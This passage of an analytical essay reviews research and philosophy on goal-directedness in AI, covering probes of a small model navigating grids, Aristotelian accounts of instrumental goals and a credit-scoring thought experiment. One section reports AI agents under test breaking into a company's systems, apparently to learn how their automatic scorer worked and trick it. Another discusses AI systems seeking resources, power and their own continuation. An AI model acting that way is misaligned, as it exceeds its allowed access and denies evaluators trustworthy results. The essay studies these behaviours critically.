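The researchers assume that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If a model makes only a partial effort on both, they will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also measure only how well a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Developers may have trained the models to finish quickly, and a model that skips measurements could be pursuing that goal very effectively.

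### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a single model, OpenAI's fairly small GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. They had it move through square grids, one step at a time, toward a goal. The model received the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times on each grid.

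The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floors to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and not just following a habit, such as going right.

The researchers then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the suboptimal moves, 75% went toward the key.

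The second figure is less striking than it sounds. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, and only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal. A step on a grid usually moves the model either closer to the key or further from it, so perhaps half of its mistakes would have been toward the key by chance. The 17% figure is better evidence that the key attracted the model.

In another test, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on identical grids without a key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

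Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its prompt didn't fully override this association. If they are right, something besides the goal in the prompt influenced its behaviour, though this may have been a habit rather than a second goal. We could use Kenton and colleagues' criterion to find out, by telling the model that picking up the key loses the game and seeing whether it still picks it up.

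### Looking inside the model

A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing its goal, but with a mistaken picture of the grid. Arghal and colleagues therefore tried to reconstruct this picture from the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes a text. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was on a square from these activations and the square's coordinates.

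The probe recovered an imprecise map, identifying about 70% of squares correctly. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It usually located the model and the goal, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the model or the goal, and it often missed walls. Even on the largest grids, its best estimates of the two positions were less than two steps off on average.

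The researchers then checked how many of the model's moves were optimal on the blurred map. On average, 82.5% of all its moves were, and so were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid. They concluded that a faulty picture of the grid explains many of the model's mistakes. This is plausible, but some wrong moves will be optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the blurred map did in nearly every condition.

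Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. Using activations from before the model wrote out its reasoning, it got the first move right in 41.5% of cases and all of the first five right in 7.3%. Random guessing would get all five right in only 0.1% of cases, but this is a low standard because a route often continues in the same direction for several steps. With activations from after the reasoning, the probe got the first move right in 66.5% of cases, but the probes recovered the map and the later moves less accurately than before.

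A probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing the activations in a single layer, at the points where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The researchers therefore leave open whether the decoded states cause the model's behaviour.

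Even if those states do cause it, a map that shows the goal square is not itself a goal, because a system that avoided the square would also need to represent its location. These results also come from one small model in a toy task, and larger models doing real work may not behave the same way.

### Are goals in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. All these goals lead to the same behaviour in the maze. To tell them apart, researchers would have to define each goal precisely and devise a situation in which they lead to different behaviour, which Rajcic and Søgaard think is impractical outside toy examples.

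Testing for a goal is harder when there is a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the smell of cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move then depends on what it thinks the other is thinking, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out. MacDermott and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by treating the system as the only agent in its surroundings, but AI agents often deal with people and with one another.

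Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a stone that craves cheese. It can't move, so whatever it does is the best it can do, and it seems to pursue its goal perfectly. They admit that MacDermott and colleagues may already have an answer, because their measure never gives a system a score above 0 for a goal it can't affect. This answer seems right, since supposing that the stone wants cheese doesn't help us predict what it will do.

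Rajcic and Søgaard argue that probes have problems too. Two systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, without representing cheese. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their probes may have been unsuitable. Their probes also used weights, whereas Arghal and colleagues used activations from a model that was working on its task, and could tell roughly where its goal was.

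Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on how we describe the goal, the options and the surroundings. The agent beside the cliff, whose moves fitted a narrower goal best, supports their point about precision. But once we have settled these matters, the score depends on how well the goal predicts the system's behaviour, so two researchers who start from the same description will get the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, though they would prefer to put agents in realistic simulations and observe what the agents do.

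The result depends more on who is judging when people assign the scores directly. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose rating AI systems from 0 to 4 on five features, including purpose and foresight, but say that nobody has yet shown that raters would agree.

### The same behaviour from different beliefs

Even when we know exactly what a system is trying to achieve, we may not know what it will do in new circumstances, because we don't know what it believes. Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments. It has learned precisely how patients do on each treatment, and it always picks the one it expects to work best. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug that improves their blood pressure.

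Bellot and colleagues describe two sets of beliefs about causes that the system might have. Both fit everything it has done and seen so far, including how often each combination of treatment, blood pressure and outcome occurs. Their equations give these average results, where 1 is the best possible:

| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Observed so far | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Expected with the new drug, on one set of beliefs | 0.2 | 0.8 |
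| Expected with the new drug, on the other set | 0.8 | 0.4 |

A system with the first set of beliefs will choose the second treatment for the new patients, and a system with the other set will choose the first. We can't determine which set a system has from these data, or from more data of the same kind, because they only cover how treatments work for people whose blood pressure is naturally good. People whose blood pressure is good because of a drug might respond differently.

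This limit applies to inferring beliefs and future choices, not goals, because Bellot and colleagues assume that we already know what the system is trying to maximise. If we have to infer the goal as well, prediction can only get harder. They also prove that observers can sometimes rule out a choice, which is more likely when the new condition was already common in the data. In the medical example, observers can't rule out either treatment.

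We could find out by giving the system cases of patients who take the second drug and seeing which treatment it recommends, before anyone acts on its advice. This is close to what Kenton and colleagues propose, since it means changing the circumstances and observing the response. But developers can't try every circumstance in advance, and some would be too dangerous to try.

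## What do the older distinctions add to the discussion of goals in AI systems?

Everitt and colleagues could test whether a model pursued the goal in its prompt because they had written the prompt. Knowing what to test is harder when several people have set goals for a system, or when nobody set the goal it seems to pursue. Some of the distinctions philosophers drew for stones, swallows and saws are useful here, though not always in the way their modern admirers suggest.

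### Whose end is it?

Trainers can teach wasps to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar. The wasps then fly toward the smell of TNT and try to feed. Their flight serves both an end imposed by the trainers, finding explosives, and an end of their own, getting sugar.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use such wasps to help explain how the output of an AI system can mean anything. Their main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so that her bank refuses her a mortgage. They suggest that what a program's output means may depend partly on what the program is for, and they list three places to look for its end:

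- **The designers.** SmartCredit is for assessing credit because its designers intended it to do that.
- **The program.** We could treat SmartCredit like a wasp and ask what helps it to survive, or whatever corresponds to survival for a program.
- **The people and the program together.** The end would then belong to the whole that they form.

Cappelen and Dever do not choose between these. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that an artefact, unlike an organism, normally gets its end from a user or designer. SmartCredit doesn't rebuild itself, so on their view it has no end of its own. But they don't think this separates every organism from every possible machine.

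It is hard to say what survival would mean for SmartCredit. Banks keep programs that make money, so making money may help SmartCredit stay in use. That doesn't show that it makes money in order to stay in use. Aristotle's horse likewise became safe by coming back, though it didn't come back in order to be safe.

The designers' intentions are a better place to look for a system's goals, but training complicates matters. In another of Cappelen and Dever's stories, a programmer trains a system on old loans to spot customers who will default. She then notices that some mistakes cost more than others, so she penalises each mistake by the amount of money it loses. The system may now make more mistakes about who will default and still save the bank money. Finally, the only feedback she gives it is how well the bank is doing overall. Profits rise sharply, but when the chief executive asks what the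 program looks for in an application, the programmer doesn't know.

She could say that it looks for loans that are good for the bank. Cappelen and Dever think this answer is incomplete. If a human adviser gave it, we would suspect him of not telling us his method. He must be looking for some feature of the applications, and the bank's interests are only the reason he looks for it.

Suppose the program refuses nearly everyone who has recently moved house. The bank imposed the end of making money, but nobody chose this tendency. It isn't an intrinsic end in Aristotle's sense either, because refusing these people does the program no good. An archer knows what he is aiming at, and Aquinas's God knows what nature he has given an acorn, but the programmer knows only what she rewarded. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a program that can revise its own scoring rule, in which case she might not even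 know what is being rewarded.

The distinction between imposed and intrinsic ends still helps us decide what counts as a failure. If the bank wanted a program that finds reliable borrowers, the program fails when it rejects one, even if its training produced exactly that behavior. But knowing what the bank wanted isn't enough to predict whom the program will reject next.

### The stone and the ledge

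A falling stone reliably moves downward, but hardly anyone now thinks it is aiming for the ground. It is therefore a good test case for the measures of goal-directedness that researchers apply to AI systems.

If we treat the stone's path as a choice, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it the highest possible score for the goal of being lower. But that score depends on how many directions we list, even though the stone's fall is the same. With four directions it is ln 4, and adding forward and backward raises it to ln 6, or about 1.79. If we say that an unsupported stone can only go down, it has one option and scores ln 1, which is 0.

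The direction the stone takes affects how low it gets, so MacDermott and colleagues' rule about goals that a system can't affect doesn't exclude the stone. They recommend treating a score as the evidence that the chosen variables provide about a system's goals. For the stone, that evidence is worthless unless we have some reason to think the stone could have gone another way.

Kenton and colleagues' criterion gives a more sensible result. Suppose a stone is falling toward a ledge with a deep shaft just to one side. Something that adapted its behaviour in order to get lower would move toward the shaft, but the stone lands on the ledge.

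This would not have surprised the scholastics, who thought that a stone's inclination was fixed on one outcome and that only things with awareness could respond to what they perceived. A stone that fails the test may still have a natural inclination, but one unlike the appetite of a dog, which would go round the ledge to reach its food. For anyone worried about an AI system, this difference matters more than a high score, because a system that adapts may find a way round any obstacle people put in front of it.

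A system could pass the test without representing its end. For example, if the trainers put the sugar with a different smell, the wasps may learn to follow that smell instead. Their switch would be evidence that they are after sugar, but not that they have any idea of sugar.

### Two motives for one break-in

Language models provide more evidence than wasps do, because many of them write out their reasoning before they act. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Outside researchers studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

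The agents might have been trying to steal the answers to their tasks, or to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Either motive would explain the break-in. The investigators concluded that learning about the scorer seemed to be the more important motive. They noted that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, and an impossible task has no proper solution to steal.

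The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put this check in place. A check that doesn't exist can't guide behaviour, so we have to explain the agents' efforts to get round it by something in the agents themselves. Buridan likewise explained the old woman's walk to church by her intention, not by the mass.

The two motives also suggest different remedies. If the agents were after answers, OpenAI could have tried to keep them away from Hugging Face by making sure there were none to find there. If they wanted to understand the scorer, removing the answers would not have helped. Telling them how the scorer worked might have, but it might also have made cheating easier.

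A model's written reasoning may not be what causes its behaviour, just as people sometimes give reasons that are not their real ones. Researchers could test this by correcting the agents' belief about the check and seeing whether they still tried to get round it. METR's investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. Their judgement about the motives of the agents they studied is reasonable, but it depends on how well the records reflect those motives.

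### Are instrumental goals like the iron in a saw?

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps with something else. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to seek resources, power and their own continued operation, since these are useful for many different purposes. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, acknowledges that the empirical evidence is still limited, and asks what kind of thing such goals would be. His argument runs:

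1. An AI system is an artefact, so people impose its ends on it through design, training and use.
2. Once a thing has an end, whatever that end requires is hypothetically necessary, as iron is for a saw.
3. A system that pursues an end for a long time, where resources are limited, may need more of them even if nobody told it to acquire any.
4. Some instrumental goals therefore follow from the ends and circumstances that people have given the system, and are not malfunctions.
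5. Others arise by accident, when training, a user's request and the system's surroundings combine in a way that nobody foresaw.
6. We can't debug away what an end requires, or foresee every accident, so we should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them.

This explains how a system could regularly do things that its makers never intended, without supposing that it has desires. Fourie also points out that an AI system can have several imposed ends at once. The goal of its training may differ from the goal of the company that uses it, and both may differ from what its users want. These ends can interact to produce behaviour that nobody asked for.

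But hypothetical necessity doesn't make anything happen. A carpenter who has no iron may have to go without a saw, and an AI system that needs more resources may likewise fail at its task. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, models that needed more measurements to build a tall tower often didn't take them. For a requirement to become a goal, the system must also tend to work out what its end requires and then do it. Training can make that tendency stronger or weaker. Tasks also rarely strictly require more money or computing power, even when these would help.

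Fourie accepts that artefacts have no nature in Aristotle's sense, so although he calls instrumental goals structural, they don't belong to an AI system as falling belongs to a stone. Silicon conducts electricity by nature, but its nature doesn't make a program running on it seek resources. On his account, whether the program needs resources depends on its end, how far ahead it plans and its surroundings, all of which people can change. He suggests that developers could make systems plan less far ahead, which would reduce their need to acquire resources or preserve themselves. If this worked well enough, a system would no longer have those goals, so they wouldn't need to be managed.

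A structural feature can therefore be avoidable. Ordinary steel saws rust because of what they are made of, but a manufacturer can use stainless steel, which still contains the iron a saw needs. Calling a tendency structural also doesn't make it acceptable, and Fourie says his view doesn't imply accepting harmful behaviour. He wants people to shape a system's ends, limits and surroundings so that whatever it needs to do is safe. This is good advice, but it doesn't depend on the contrast with software bugs, because engineers can't find every bug and so also try to limit the damage bugs can do.

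It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether a goal is instrumental. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for goals about that state as for goals about the outcome. A mouse that can eat its cheese only by standing on a certain square will seem at least as interested in the square as in the cheese. We would have to move the cheese away from the square to find out which the mouse wants.

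Structure and accident can also be hard to separate, as in the July incident. Many of the agents had tasks that a mistake in the test had made impossible. If their end was a passing score, tricking the scorer was the only means left, which sounds like hypothetical necessity. But they were also in this position by accident, since nobody had meant to give them impossible tasks.

Aristotle would ask whether the agents cheat always or for the most part. If they also cheat when their tasks are possible, correcting the faulty tasks will not solve the problem. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a broader pattern. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes.

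### Do the distinctions change any predictions?

A sceptic may reply that these distinctions matter only where they change what we expect to happen. Two physicists can disagree about whether a stone has an inclination and still calculate the same time for its trip through the Earth.

Rajcic and Søgaard offer a similar example, in which a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. We could say that the mouse is pursuing the black hole with complete success or that it is wandering at random, since the outcome would be the same. They conclude that goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits the system it describes, which would make it pointless to ask what the mouse really wants.

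The sceptic is right about the stone and the black hole, but what we should expect in the next test does depend on the agents' motives in July and on whether they would have cheated on tasks that were possible. The question of whose end a system has is harder to defend in this way, because Lucie's score is 550 whether SmartCredit's end belongs to the designers, to the program, or to the people and the program together.

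The answer affects whether Lucie's score is a mistake. If she would have repaid her loan but earned the bank very little, refusing her is a mistake for a program meant to find reliable borrowers, but perhaps not for one meant to make money. The sceptic can say this difference lies in what people want from SmartCredit and not in the program itself. That seems right for SmartCredit, but not for the wasp, which goes hungry if there is no sugar in the TNT.
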